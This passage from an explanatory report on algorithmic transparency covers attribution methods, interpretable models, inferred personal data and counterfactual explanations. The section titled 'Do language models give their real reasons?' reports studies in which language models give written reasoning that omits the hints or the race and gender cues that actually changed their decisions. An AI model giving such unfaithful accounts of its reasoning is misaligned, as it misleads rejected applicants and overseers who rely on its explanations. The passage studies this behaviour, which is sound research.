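SHAP is one of many attribution methods. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often these methods contradict each other and what users do about it. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed.

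The data scientists meant that the methods picked out different top factors, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One had seen a loan refusal for which one explanation treated a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another treated it as a reason against it. The data scientists did not count differences in the numbers themselves, because they thought the methods' numbers were not comparable.

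The researchers then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. One dataset covered 4,937 defendants with seven factors each, and the model predicted whether COMPAS would rate them as high-risk. For a neural network trained on these records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the factors in broadly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 factors. It was stronger still on news text, where each word is a factor. Most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same positions.

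Some of this disagreement is to be expected, because the methods measure different things. Gradient and SmoothGrad estimate how quickly the output would change if a factor changed slightly. In a simple weighted sum, that is the factor's weight. Gradient × Input multiplies this figure by the person's own value for the factor, which gives something closer to influence, and Integrated Gradients does roughly the same relative to a starting point. Krishna and colleagues found strong agreement within each of these pairs and strong disagreement between them. A factor can have a large weight and no influence on a particular person's result, so methods that measure weight should disagree with methods that measure influence.

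That defence works only if people know which quantity they are looking at, and the last part of the study suggests they don't. About 25 researchers and engineers looked at pairs of explanations for the same defendant and said which they would rely on. They judged that the two mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases, though the study deliberately included examples with various levels of disagreement. In 86% of answers about how they settled such conflicts, participants either cited an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do. When two methods disagreed, they chose the SHAP method about two-thirds of the time.

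An organisation that has to give reasons could exploit this by running six methods and sending the applicant the least embarrassing explanation, all without stating anything false.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between explanation methods one of the goals of training, so a developer can decide how much disagreement to accept. This may well produce a model that is easier to explain, but two methods can agree on a misleading answer. In the example of the missed payment and the short credit history, a second method that assigned contributions the way SHAP does would also have given 10 and 10.

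### What no attribution can deliver

The table of three rules is a small example of a general result that Bilodeau and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; journal version 2024). Their theorems cover methods with two properties: the credits add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and the credits for a sum of two models equal the sum of the credits for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

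If the class of possible models is rich enough, the credit assigned to income in explaining an applicant's predicted risk doesn't reveal how the model behaves near her actual situation. For example, whatever the credit, there is a possible model in which her risk falls as her income rises and another in which it rises. Someone who sees only the credit can do no better than guess which of the two she faces.

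Bilodeau and colleagues accept that any summary of a model must sometimes give the same result for two different models. They argue that this ambiguity affects the very questions people use attributions to answer, such as whether earning more would help. The theorem concerns the worst case and does not show how often the problem arises in real lending models. Someone who also knows that the model is a plain weighted sum can learn a good deal from the attributions.

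They advise deciding what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. If the applicant wants to know whether an extra €200 a month would change the result, the bank can add €200 to her income and run the model again. This takes a fraction of a second and gives a definite answer for that model, but someone has to think of the question first.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) extends this line of work to rankings of factors, such as the four reasons in a lender's letter. It proves that when factors are correlated, no ranking can be at once faithful (it matches the model it describes), stable (it stays the same when the developer swaps the model for an equally good one) and complete (for any two factors, it shows which matters more).

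The core of the proof compares two equally good models, one that relies more on income than on postcode and one that relies more on postcode. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and postcode first for the other, but a stable ranking must give the same order for both. The only way to avoid the contradiction is to leave the order of the two factors open, which makes the ranking incomplete. A proof-checking program has verified the theorem.

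The paper also calculates how unevenly credit can be split between correlated factors. In boosted trees, which correct one another's errors as Rotterdam's did, the factor the model happens to use first can get most of the credit. In an idealised version, the ratio between the credits of two factors is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.9, one factor would appear more than five times as important as the other, although they carry nearly the same information. Lasso, a method that drops redundant factors, may give one of the two all the credit. Random forests, which build many trees independently and average them, tend to split the credit more evenly.

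Overlapping factors could also distort the importance figures that Rotterdam released. If language's importance was split among the model's 20 or so language variables, a reader who read the figures one at a time could easily have underestimated how much language mattered. Someone would have had to group those variables and test them together.

Completeness is the easiest of the three properties to give up. A lender could write that missed payments mattered most and that income and postcode came next, but that it can't separate the effects of those two factors. This would be less tidy but more accurate than a numbered list of reasons. *The Attribution Impossibility* includes a template for telling people how unstable a ranking is.

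### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks researchers should stop trying to explain opaque models used for serious decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation of such a model must be wrong in some cases. If it always matched the model, the organisation could have used the explanation to make its decisions instead.

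Rudin thinks this kind of error has already misled the public about COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica, who could not see the formula, fitted a simple model to its scores and concluded that the scores depended on race even after allowing for criminal history and age. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to depend on age in a more complicated way than their model allowed, and that this mismatch could have produced the apparent effect of race. She concludes only that outsiders can't reliably infer COMPAS's factors from an approximation, not that COMPAS is fair.

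Her alternative is a model that people can read, such as a points table or a short list of rules. One of her examples predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if any of these is true:

- he is a man aged 18 to 20;
- the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences;
- the defendant has more than three prior offences.

A learning procedure found these rules in the same Florida records that ProPublica used. They predicted arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, which may use more than 130 items of information. Defendants can check in seconds which rule applied to them. They can also see that the rules use sex and age, and object to that.

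A readable model can be about as accurate as an opaque one, though people often assume otherwise. *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (Rudin and Radin, 2019) describes a 2018 competition, held by the credit-scoring company FICO and several universities, in which teams had to build an opaque model of loan repayment and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead. On these data, the accuracy of methods ranging from classical statistics to deep neural networks differed by less than 1%, which was within the range expected from chance.

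*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that predicts which pneumonia patients will die. The model adds up curves, one for each factor or pair of factors, that a doctor can inspect. It did slightly better than a random forest. The curves showed that it treated asthma as a sign of low risk, because hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, some of these patients could have died. An opaque model trained on the same records would probably have learned the same pattern, and nobody would have known to remove it.

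These are strong results for data that fit into a table of meaningful columns, as data in credit and welfare usually do. But interpretable models are sometimes less accurate than opaque ones. If accuracy fell by one percentage point, a lender that decides a million applications would make 10,000 more mistakes, and those mistakes would also affect people. It is sensible to measure the difference in accuracy for the system in question before accepting that it justifies an opaque model.

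Rudin uses the Rashomon effect to support her position. If a great many models are about equally accurate, there is a good chance that at least one is simple. The effect also limits what her approach can offer. A readable model provides faithful reasons, but another equally readable and accurate table might have produced different reasons or approved the applicant, so the bank still has to defend its choice of table.

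Nobody has a good points table for free text, so an employer who wants software to read a covering letter, or a caseworker who wants a summary of a family's file, will probably use a language model.

### Do language models give their real reasons?

A language model can explain a decision in ordinary prose, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. These explanations may not tell a rejected job candidate the actual reasons for the decision. The model generates them in the same way as any other text, by producing likely words, and nothing in that process guarantees that they match the computation that led to the decision.

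Researchers test whether a model's explanation is faithful to how it reached its answer by changing something that ought not to matter. If the answer changes and the explanation never mentions the change, the explanation is not faithful. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave two early chatbot models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it even when it was wrong. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers checked 426 explanations for signs of the bias, and only one mentioned it.

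Those models did not have the long training in step-by-step reasoning that came later. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two that did. They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and looked only at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both rates were much higher than one in 426, though the tests were different, but most explanations still omitted the hint that had changed the answer.

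Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran a more realistic test, on hiring, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They asked several commercial and open models whether to interview candidates, using the same CVs with details changed to suggest a different race or gender. With a bare prompt, an instruction not to discriminate removed most of the bias. When the prompt also included context a real employer would supply, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models could also infer race from indirect clues such as a candidate's college.

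The models' written reasoning showed none of this. It discussed skills and experience and did not mention race or gender, so a rejected candidate who asked for the reasons would have received a sensible explanation about his qualifications.

The paragraph might even have been right about him. A gap of 12 points in interview rates means that changing the name made no difference to most candidates, and their qualifications may well have decided the outcome. No single explanation can show which candidates the name did affect. Finding out requires running the CV again with another name, preferably several times, because a language model's answers can vary from run to run.

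Karvonen and Marks also found directions in the open models' internal activity that corresponded to race and gender, and neutralised them while the models read CVs. The difference in interview rates usually fell below one percentage point and always below 2.5. So researchers can sometimes locate a deciding factor in a neural network and confirm its role by removing it, even though the network has no readable weight for it. This requires access to the model's internals, which an employer who rents a commercial model does not have. The researchers also knew which factors to look for.

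More recent work tries to find factors that nobody suspected. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) use one language model to propose factors that might affect another model's decisions. Their program then edits applications to add or remove each factor, measures whether the decisions change, and checks whether the model's reasoning cites the factor. They ran it on six models in hiring, lending and university admissions. It found the effects of race and gender that earlier studies had found by hand, as well as effects of other factors, such as speaking Spanish or writing in a formal style, that those studies had not found. Anyone who can submit applications and read the results can use the method, so a regulator or a newspaper could use it. It reveals patterns over many applications, and it can miss any factor that the first model doesn't propose.

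In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) test whether a model can learn to report how much weight it gives each factor in a decision. Such reports are hard to check because nobody knows the true weights, so the researchers trained known weights into two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The models learned to choose between pairs of flats, loans, holidays and other options according to randomly generated preferences. For flats, natural light might count twice as much as quiet surroundings. The training examples showed the choices but never stated the weights.

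The researchers then asked the models how heavily they had weighed each attribute. The models' answers correlated moderately with the true weights, at about 0.5. Further training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlation to about 0.75. Reports also improved for decisions the models had not been trained to report on, which suggests that they had learned something about describing their own choices and had not just memorised the right answers.

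It is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants opaque systems to disclose their criteria. But a correlation of 0.75 still leaves room for large errors about a single attribute, and each of these decisions involved a short list of attributes that the researchers had named in advance, which a model reading a CV does not have. The researchers also had no reason to give their models a preference that an employer would want to hide, such as one for younger candidates, and the hiring studies suggest that stated reasons are least reliable for such preferences. An employer could check a reported weight by changing the attribute in a few hundred CVs and counting how many decisions changed, but a rejected candidate could not do this with only one CV and one letter.

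## Can people see and correct what a system has inferred about them?

A rejected candidate can't test an employer's model on hundreds of CVs, but if she could see what it had inferred about her, she could check that against what she knows about herself. She might notice, for example, that the model had mistaken her for a recent graduate or for someone about to move abroad.

Systems usually reach such conclusions by comparing people. A company might start with customers who have said they are parents and look for records that set them apart from other customers. When a new customer's records look similar, the company labels her a parent too. The California Attorney General's *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022) cites research in which phone habits, such as letting the battery run out, predicted creditworthiness, and Facebook "likes" predicted ethnicity, sexual orientation and political views.

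A pattern that holds for most people can still be wrong about one of them. Custers and Vrabec (2024), in *Tell me something new*, imagine that 55% of teenagers are gamers and that John is a teenager. A company that knows nothing else about him can correctly say that he has a 55% chance of being a gamer. If it records every teenager as a gamer, it will be wrong about 45 in every 100, even though it has all their ages right.

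The error rate can be much worse when the trait is rare. Suppose a shop has 10,000 customers, of whom 200 are pregnant, and its software flags 90% of the pregnant customers and 5% of the others. It will flag 180 people who are pregnant and 490 who are not, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged customers are not pregnant. A woman among the 490 could check her whole purchase history and find no mistakes.

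### What correction could mean

What she can do about a wrong inference depends on whether anyone can tell that it is wrong.

| Inference | Who can settle it | What correction could mean |
|---|---|---|
| She is 16 | Anyone who sees her passport | Replacing the guess with the fact |
| She is interested in running | She can | Deleting or changing the topic |
| She will default within five years | Nobody yet | Correcting the inputs, adding missing facts, or reassessing her case |

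Age is the simplest case, although a company may want proof because some people have a reason to lie about it. Few people have a reason to lie about whether they run, so a company can usually take the user's word for it.

Nobody can check a prediction that an applicant will default within five years until the five years are over, and if the bank refuses the loan because of the prediction, nobody will ever find out whether it was right. The applicant can still ask the bank to correct a wrong input and run the model again, or to consider something the model left out, such as a signed contract for a better job. She could also challenge the bank's sources and method under the right to reasonable inferences that Wachter and Mittelstadt propose.

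A regulator with records of many loans can test such predictions as a group. If the model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 10% risk of default, about 100 of them should default. But the regulator can't tell from this test whether a particular applicant would have defaulted.

### Facebook's reasons for its ads

Advertising platforms have for years shown users some of what they infer about them, so researchers have been able to check these disclosures. Facebook added a "Why am I seeing this?" button to its ads and a preferences page listing attributes it had inferred about each user. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues tested both in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018).

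The process that leads to an ad can be divided into three steps. Facebook infers attributes from what people do, an advertiser chooses which attributes to target, and an auction decides which of the competing ads each person sees. Facebook's explanations covered only the first two steps. They could not have shown why Lambrecht and Tucker's careers advertisement reached more men than women, because that difference arose in the auction.

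Thirty-five volunteers, recruited from the researchers' colleagues and families, installed a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw, Facebook's stated reasons for showing them, and the contents of their preferences pages. The extension collected 26,173 ads. The researchers couldn't know how other advertisers had chosen their targets, so they also ran 135 ad campaigns of their own aimed at the volunteers. For the 96 campaigns that reached at least one volunteer, they could compare Facebook's stated reason with the attributes they had picked.

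The reasons Facebook gave users for seeing an ad were incomplete. In 79 experiments the researchers targeted people who had two or three attributes, and Facebook never showed more than one of them. When the attributes were of the same type, such as two interests, it always showed the more common one. If an advertiser targeted people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), Facebook would mention only video games. That reason was true, but it told the user less about why the advertiser had picked her than photography would have. An advertiser could probably also hide a sensitive attribute by adding a very common one.

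Some of the notices were also misleading. After the main reason, Facebook listed other reasons that "may" apply, including that the advertiser wanted to reach people in a certain place. In 65 experiments the researchers chose no location, yet Facebook suggested that they had and named the place where the user was. Andreou and colleagues call this misleading rather than incorrect because of the "may", and they don't think Facebook did it on purpose.

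Facebook disclosed least about data it had bought. In the United States, 45% of the attributes available to advertisers, including income and net worth, came from data brokers, which collect information from sources such as shops and public records. When the researchers used an attribute from the broker Acxiom, Facebook told the user only that the audience came from Acxiom's data. It left broker attributes off the preferences page. A Facebook representative had told ProPublica this was deliberate, because Facebook had not collected the data itself.

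The preferences page listed an average of 247 attributes per volunteer, and about 4% of them changed each day. Facebook kept no history, so a user who looked in June could not see which attributes advertisers had used in May. It gave reasons for interests, but 97% of these reasons were too vague to act on. Facebook might tell a user that she had an interest "because you liked a page related to" it without saying which page, so she could not tell what to unlike to stop Facebook from inferring the interest again.

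A single notice with a missing attribute is enough to show that Facebook's notices could be incomplete, so it matters little that 35 volunteers can't represent Facebook's users. The finding about which attribute Facebook chose to show is less certain because it rests on a few dozen tests.

Meta, Facebook's owner, has since relied more on its own AI to find an audience for each ad, partly because privacy rules such as Apple's have restricted tracking. This makes a complete list of the advertiser's choices less useful. An advertiser may specify only adults in Germany and let Meta's model select which of them see the ad.

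### Tools for changing an inference

Instagram, which Meta also owns, now lets people edit some of what it infers. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), users can read an AI-generated summary of the topics that influence their recommendations on a page called "Your Algorithm", and can type in topics they want to see more or less of. The tool launched for short videos in the United States in December 2025, and by June 2026 it covered recommendations across the app worldwide, in English. Some recommended posts also carry a label such as "From Running", which users can click to change their preferences.

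Users see topics but not the actions that led Instagram to infer them or how much each topic counts. The announcement is about recommended posts and doesn't mention inferred age or income, or the attributes advertisers use. The AI-written summary simplifies a complex system, and Instagram has not published evidence that the topics it lists matter most.

Instagram says that recommendations change everywhere in the app when a user edits her topics. Outsiders could test this by creating pairs of similar accounts, changing the topics on one account in each pair, and comparing the posts the two receive. Social Media Today doubts that most people will use the tool, since few have used similar controls in the past. It also points out that Instagram takes a risk by offering it, because AI recommendations have been increasing the time people spend in the app.

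ChatGPT's age prediction has more serious consequences for the user. OpenAI uses it to decide which accounts probably belong to people under 18, and restricts those accounts by, for example, showing them less violent or sexual content. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the age of the account, the times of day the person is usually active, how they use ChatGPT and the age they gave. If OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age, it applies the restrictions.

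OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page, lists the general topics of a user's conversations as another signal. The prediction can override the date of birth she gave at sign-up. Her settings show whether ChatGPT treats her as under or over 18, but OpenAI does not tell her which signals counted in her case or how confident the model was. An adult student who asks for homework help late at night and is wrongly treated as under 18 can only guess why.

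She can still get the result corrected. Persona, an outside company, checks a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. If it confirms that she is an adult, OpenAI removes the restrictions on what ChatGPT will do for her and stops predicting her age.

Even so, verification may replace one guess with another. Persona sends OpenAI either a date of birth or "an age prediction", which presumably comes from the selfie. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, a failed check may leave the restrictions in place, and someone who fails too many times has to contact support. Accounts that OpenAI already treats as adult have no "Verify age" option in their settings, so a 15-year-old whom the model estimates to be 30 can't correct the mistake there.

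### A chatbot's guesses about its user

OpenAI built age prediction as a separate system with a result it can display. A chatbot may also infer things about its user without being asked to. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to read such inferences from LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, and show them to the user during the conversation.

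They needed conversations with people whose age, gender, education and socioeconomic status they knew. Since they could not find any, they had language models play the users and generated 13,900 conversations. After each one they added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is", stopped before the answer, and recorded the network's internal activity at that point, which consists of 5,120 numbers in each layer. They then trained a formula called a linear probe to recognise each group, such as older adults:

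probability = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀)

Each x is one of the internal numbers, each θ is a weight learned from the conversations, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula works like a simple credit score, except that none of its 5,120 factors is meaningful on its own.

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses in its answers. To check for this, the researchers trained a second set of probes and used them to shift the model's internal activity towards a particular group, such as from low to high status. They asked 30 questions for each trait and had GPT-4, a more capable model, match each pair of answers to the two kinds of user.

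| Test | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the trait from new synthetic conversations | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Changing the answer as expected | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The content of the answers changed as well as the tone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's status to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

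Nineteen people then used the dashboard while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. The readings were less accurate for them than for the invented users. After six exchanges, the readings matched people's actual age, gender and education 78% of the time. Over the whole conversation, the readings were correct more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). The researchers hadn't asked participants about their socioeconomic status, so they couldn't check that reading.

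A reading could be useful even when it was wrong about the user, because it showed how the chatbot was treating them. One man saw that the dashboard listed him as female, and the chatbot was in fact suggesting dresses. A dashboard that showed only verified facts would have hidden the cause of the bad advice.

Users could also change the readings and have the chatbot answer again, and nearly half found biased answers this way. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he set his status to low. Three people got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Another participant, a woman who got better answers as a man, said it made her sad that the settings that produced them didn't match who she was.

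Many chatbots also have a memory feature that stores details from earlier conversations. A list of those details would not have revealed the chatbot's guess about status, which appeared only in its internal activity while it was answering.

The participants were mostly highly educated people with a background in science or technology, so others might react differently. Llama 2 is an old model, but the method is not limited to it. Karvonen and Marks later used internal directions for race and gender to reduce bias in other open models' hiring decisions. Researchers must choose the traits to look for beforehand. The method also requires access to a model's internals, so a company could offer such a dashboard for its own chatbot, but a user could not build one herself.

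### Whether the law gives access

In Europe, a person's right to see an inference depends on whether the inference counts as personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union took a narrow view of personal data in *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014). Three applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the internal memos in which officials explained their draft decisions. The Court held that the facts about the applicants in these memos were personal data but that the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that an applicant can check and correct his nationality, but not an official's application of the law to his case. It also ruled that the ministry could provide a full summary of the personal data instead of a copy of the memo.

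The Dutch ministry used to release these memos on request. It stopped in 2009 because of the workload, because applicants often misunderstood the analysis, and because officials had begun to write down less of their discussions. A right to see inferences may similarly lead organisations to keep fewer records, much as in Diakopoulos's example of the program that computes race and never saves it.

Three years later, the CJEU took a wider view of personal data in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and wanted to see his marked script. The Court held that personal data can include opinions and assessments if their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. The examiner's comments qualified because they assessed Nowak's knowledge and competence.

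The two judgments can be reconciled. The examiner's comment was about Nowak, while the legal analysis was about how the law applied to an applicant. On that reading, a bank's estimate that a loan applicant will probably default is personal data because it is an assessment of her. The bank's reasons for refusing everyone above a certain risk look more like the legal analysis. She would need a different right to obtain them, such as the right to information about a decision's logic.

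Both cases arose under the 1995 data protection directive, but its successor, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), defines personal data in much the same way. Even if an inference counts as personal data, the GDPR's rights are worded differently and may not all cover it. Custers and Vrabec conclude from the text that the right of access covers inferred data only partly, the right to rectification does not cover them, and the right to erasure does. If they are right, John could have the label "gamer" deleted but could not insist that the company change it to "not a gamer".

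What an organisation must hand over is open to interpretation. In draft guidelines, the EU's data protection board included inferred data, such as the data behind a credit score. The European Banking Federation objected that sharing such sensitive data poses serious risks to banks. Custers and Vrabec observe that businesses tend to favour narrow interpretations, under which people may learn nothing they didn't already know.

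California's position is clearer. The state's Attorney General concluded in 2022 that consumers' right to know what a business has collected about them generally covers inferences the business made itself. The law refers to information collected "about" a consumer, which need not have come from her. An inference is covered if the business drew it from one of the many kinds of information the law lists and used it to build a profile of her. A shop that works out her full postcode to deliver one parcel and then deletes it has not built a profile, but one that labels her a "likely voter" has, even if it used only public records.

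The business does not have to reveal the algorithm that produced the inference, so a Californian can learn that a company considers her a homeowner without learning how it reached that conclusion. If the business claims that the inference itself is a trade secret, it has to explain why and bears the burden of proof.

The opinion does not bind the courts, and the law has large gaps. The law doesn't apply to government bodies or non-profit organisations, and it exempts some information covered by other privacy laws, including credit reporting. A refused borrower or a welfare recipient may therefore gain little from it. It covers only inferences that a business "holds", which may not include a chatbot's passing guess about someone's status.

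### When seeing an inference does harm

Showing people what a system has inferred about them can hurt them. The California Attorney General notes that wrong or outdated inferences about sensitive matters, such as pregnancy or addiction, can be especially painful. True inferences can be painful too. Custers and Vrabec give the example of life expectancy, which an insurer may estimate and which most people don't know about themselves. A woman who asks her insurer for her data to check her address may not want to see the year she will probably die.

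Other people may also see the page. Anyone who picks up the user's phone can find a list of topics that suggests an illness, a pregnancy or a sexual orientation, which she may not have told her family about. Koops saw the same risk in labelling ads on a shared computer.

In the dashboard study, five of the 19 participants found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's inferences about them, and seven worried about their privacy. One man said a wrong guess about gender could hurt someone whose friends already teased him about it. Another participant thought a poor person might find it unpleasant to have to set their own status to "low". But some preferred to know. One said that if the chatbot was always going to have a model of her, she would rather see and adjust it than have it stay invisible.

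That argument is strong when the system is already acting on the inference, because hiding the guess would not stop the chatbot from giving worse advice. It is weaker when a company would have to create a record to show the guess. A chatbot's guess about someone's income may disappear when the conversation ends, but once a dashboard turns it into a label, the company could store it or sell it to advertisers, as several participants feared.

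Correcting an inference can also require giving up more information. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults misclassified as teenagers saw the age check as an invasion of their privacy. Persona, the company that runs the check, deletes selfies and identity documents within seven days, and OpenAI never receives them. But users still have to give Persona a selfie or an identity document to correct ChatGPT's mistake.

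Companies could avoid some of these harms by keeping sensitive inferences off the main page and showing them only to users who ask and log in again. They could also let users delete an inference without supplying a correction. A woman whom a shop has wrongly labelled as pregnant could then remove the label without telling the shop anything about her health.

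## How does disclosing factors compare with explaining the decision?

A woman who has corrected a lender's guesses about her and read its points table may still ask why it refused her. Some lawyers, computer scientists and philosophers think the answer matters more to her than the lender's general criteria. In their view, the lender owes her an explanation of that particular decision, and perhaps an argument that it was right. They disagree about what an explanation must contain, and some of what they ask for is itself information about factors.

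### Questions an explanation should answer

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, looked at what American society and law already demand of human decision-makers. They define an explanation as a description, in terms people can understand, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. It should let an observer tell how far a given input influenced or determined the result. They propose that it answer at least one of these questions:

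- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

A list of the main factors helps people check that a judge considered a child's interests in a custody case, or that race played no part in a prosecution. Asking whether changing a fact would have changed the result is more useful when that fact has both proper and improper uses. Comparing cases shows whether a bank relies more heavily on income for one applicant than for a similar applicant.

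If a score is simple, someone who has the full criteria can answer most of these questions herself. The applicant in the earlier points example, who scored 390 and needed 445, could answer the first two from the bank's table and her own file. If the bank accepted her neighbour, she would also need his points to see why. But the bank could answer all three questions for her without disclosing the table.

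Doshi-Velez and colleagues don't think every decision needs an explanation, because explanations take time. Newly qualified doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but experienced doctors don't, since they make fewer mistakes and their time is worth more. People generally expect an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, when it would be useful to know about an error, and when there is some reason to suspect one.

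A loan refusal affects the applicant, and she could use an explanation to challenge it or to do better next time. But she may have no reason to suspect an error until she sees the explanation. Koops's restaurant owner could hardly have guessed that an old drug conviction had made him a security risk. Doshi-Velez and colleagues soften the requirement to have a reason for suspicion by treating it as a matter of degree and accepting several grounds, including a strange result and a decision-maker with an incentive to cheat. The requirement is still a poor test for automated decisions, because most of them look unremarkable to the people who receive them.

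### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling people what would have changed the decision. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her annual income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her one if her income had been £45,000. She learns nothing else about the model, which Wachter and colleagues regard as an advantage because a lay person could not follow the millions of interconnected variables a modern model may contain, and because companies have reasons not to reveal them.

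Counterfactuals are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time. Organisations would provide them after both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not a human took part.

The idea of counterfactual explanation comes from the philosophy of knowledge. On this account, a fact explains someone's belief if she would give up the belief were the fact false. This describes only the believer, whose belief may be foolish. Wachter and colleagues mention someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. Similarly, a bank could lend money according to star signs and still give every applicant an accurate counterfactual explanation.

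An ideal counterfactual changes the facts as little as possible, but there is often more than one way to do that. The loan applicant is 55 points short, and she could gain more than 55 points on each of the bank's four factors, so improving any one of them could be enough.

| Factor | Points now | Points she would need | Change as a share of the maximum | How soon she could do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
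| Payment history | 180 | 235 of 250 | 22% | Probably years, as she can't undo a missed payment |
| Account age | 50 | 105 of 150 | 37% | About seven years, if points rise steadily with age |
| Recent enquiries | 40 | 95 of 100 | 55% | About a year, if the bank ignores older enquiries |
| Credit use | 120 | 175 of 200 | 28% | As soon as she can pay down her debts |

The bank could truthfully give her any of these rows, or a combination of smaller changes. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes counterfactuals that give necessary reasons, which are short and informative but don't always exist, from those that give sufficient reasons, which always exist but can be very numerous. The applicant seems to have only sufficient reasons, since no single factor had to change for her to pass and many different changes would have been enough, so someone has to choose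 which of them to tell her.

### Choosing what to mention

Giving principal reasons also requires choosing a few factors and leaving out the rest. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, call both formats "feature-highlighting explanations" and argue that they are far more subjective than they look.

To find the smallest change, for example, a lender has to compare unlike things, such as a year in a job and a rise in salary. Most researchers follow Wachter and colleagues and measure the distance between the real facts x and the changed facts x′ roughly like this:

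distance = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

The sum runs over all the factors. MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how widely the people in the training data differ on factor k, so a change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. Two lenders with different data might therefore give the same person different advice, for example if one treats a year in a job as equal to $5,000 of income and the other treats it as equal to $10,000. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for her. In the loan table, payment history needs the smallest change as a share of its maximum, but she can do little to change it soon.

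Barocas and colleagues think it would make more sense to measure a change by how much money, effort or time it would take the applicant. But that amount varies from person to person, and the lender doesn't know it.

People also can't change a factor without doing something that may affect other factors. Suppose a lender tells a man that he would have qualified with $5,000 more income. He finds a better-paid job, and the lender refuses him again because he has been with his new employer for only a month. If he had waited for a raise in his old job, he might have qualified with a smaller increase, since his length of employment would have grown too. The lender's statement was true, but it left out the importance of staying with his employer. The loan applicant could similarly pay off her oldest credit card and then close it, which might make her lose points for account age.

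Advice can also fail when the model is more complex than the explanation implies. A model might favour people who have been in their job for two to four years over those who have been there for five or more. Someone told only that "length of employment" had counted against her couldn't tell whether hers was too short or too long. The lender may also retrain its model before she reapplies, so Wachter and colleagues have suggested that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must honour if she makes the change. Lenders decide the interest rate as well as whether to lend, so a borrower who learns how to qualify for an expensive loan may never find out how to qualify for a cheaper one.

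A principal reason should be whatever counted most heavily against the applicant, even if she can't change it, whereas a counterfactual is most helpful when it identifies something easy to change. Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactuals chosen for ease of change could conceal that a decision depended largely on a fixed trait such as race. The applicant might then believe the result had been under her control.

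To choose good advice for each person, a lender would need to know about her health, family and plans, so it would have to intrude further into her life to respect her autonomy. Without that knowledge, it has to guess, or it can choose advice that benefits itself, such as steps that lead her to the interest rate that earns it the most.

Some researchers would let the applicant choose from a varied set of counterfactuals or explore with an interactive tool. Barocas and colleagues point out that enough counterfactuals, or enough use of the tool, will eventually reveal the model. She could work out a points table very quickly, because each time she changed one factor and saw the new score, she would learn another entry.

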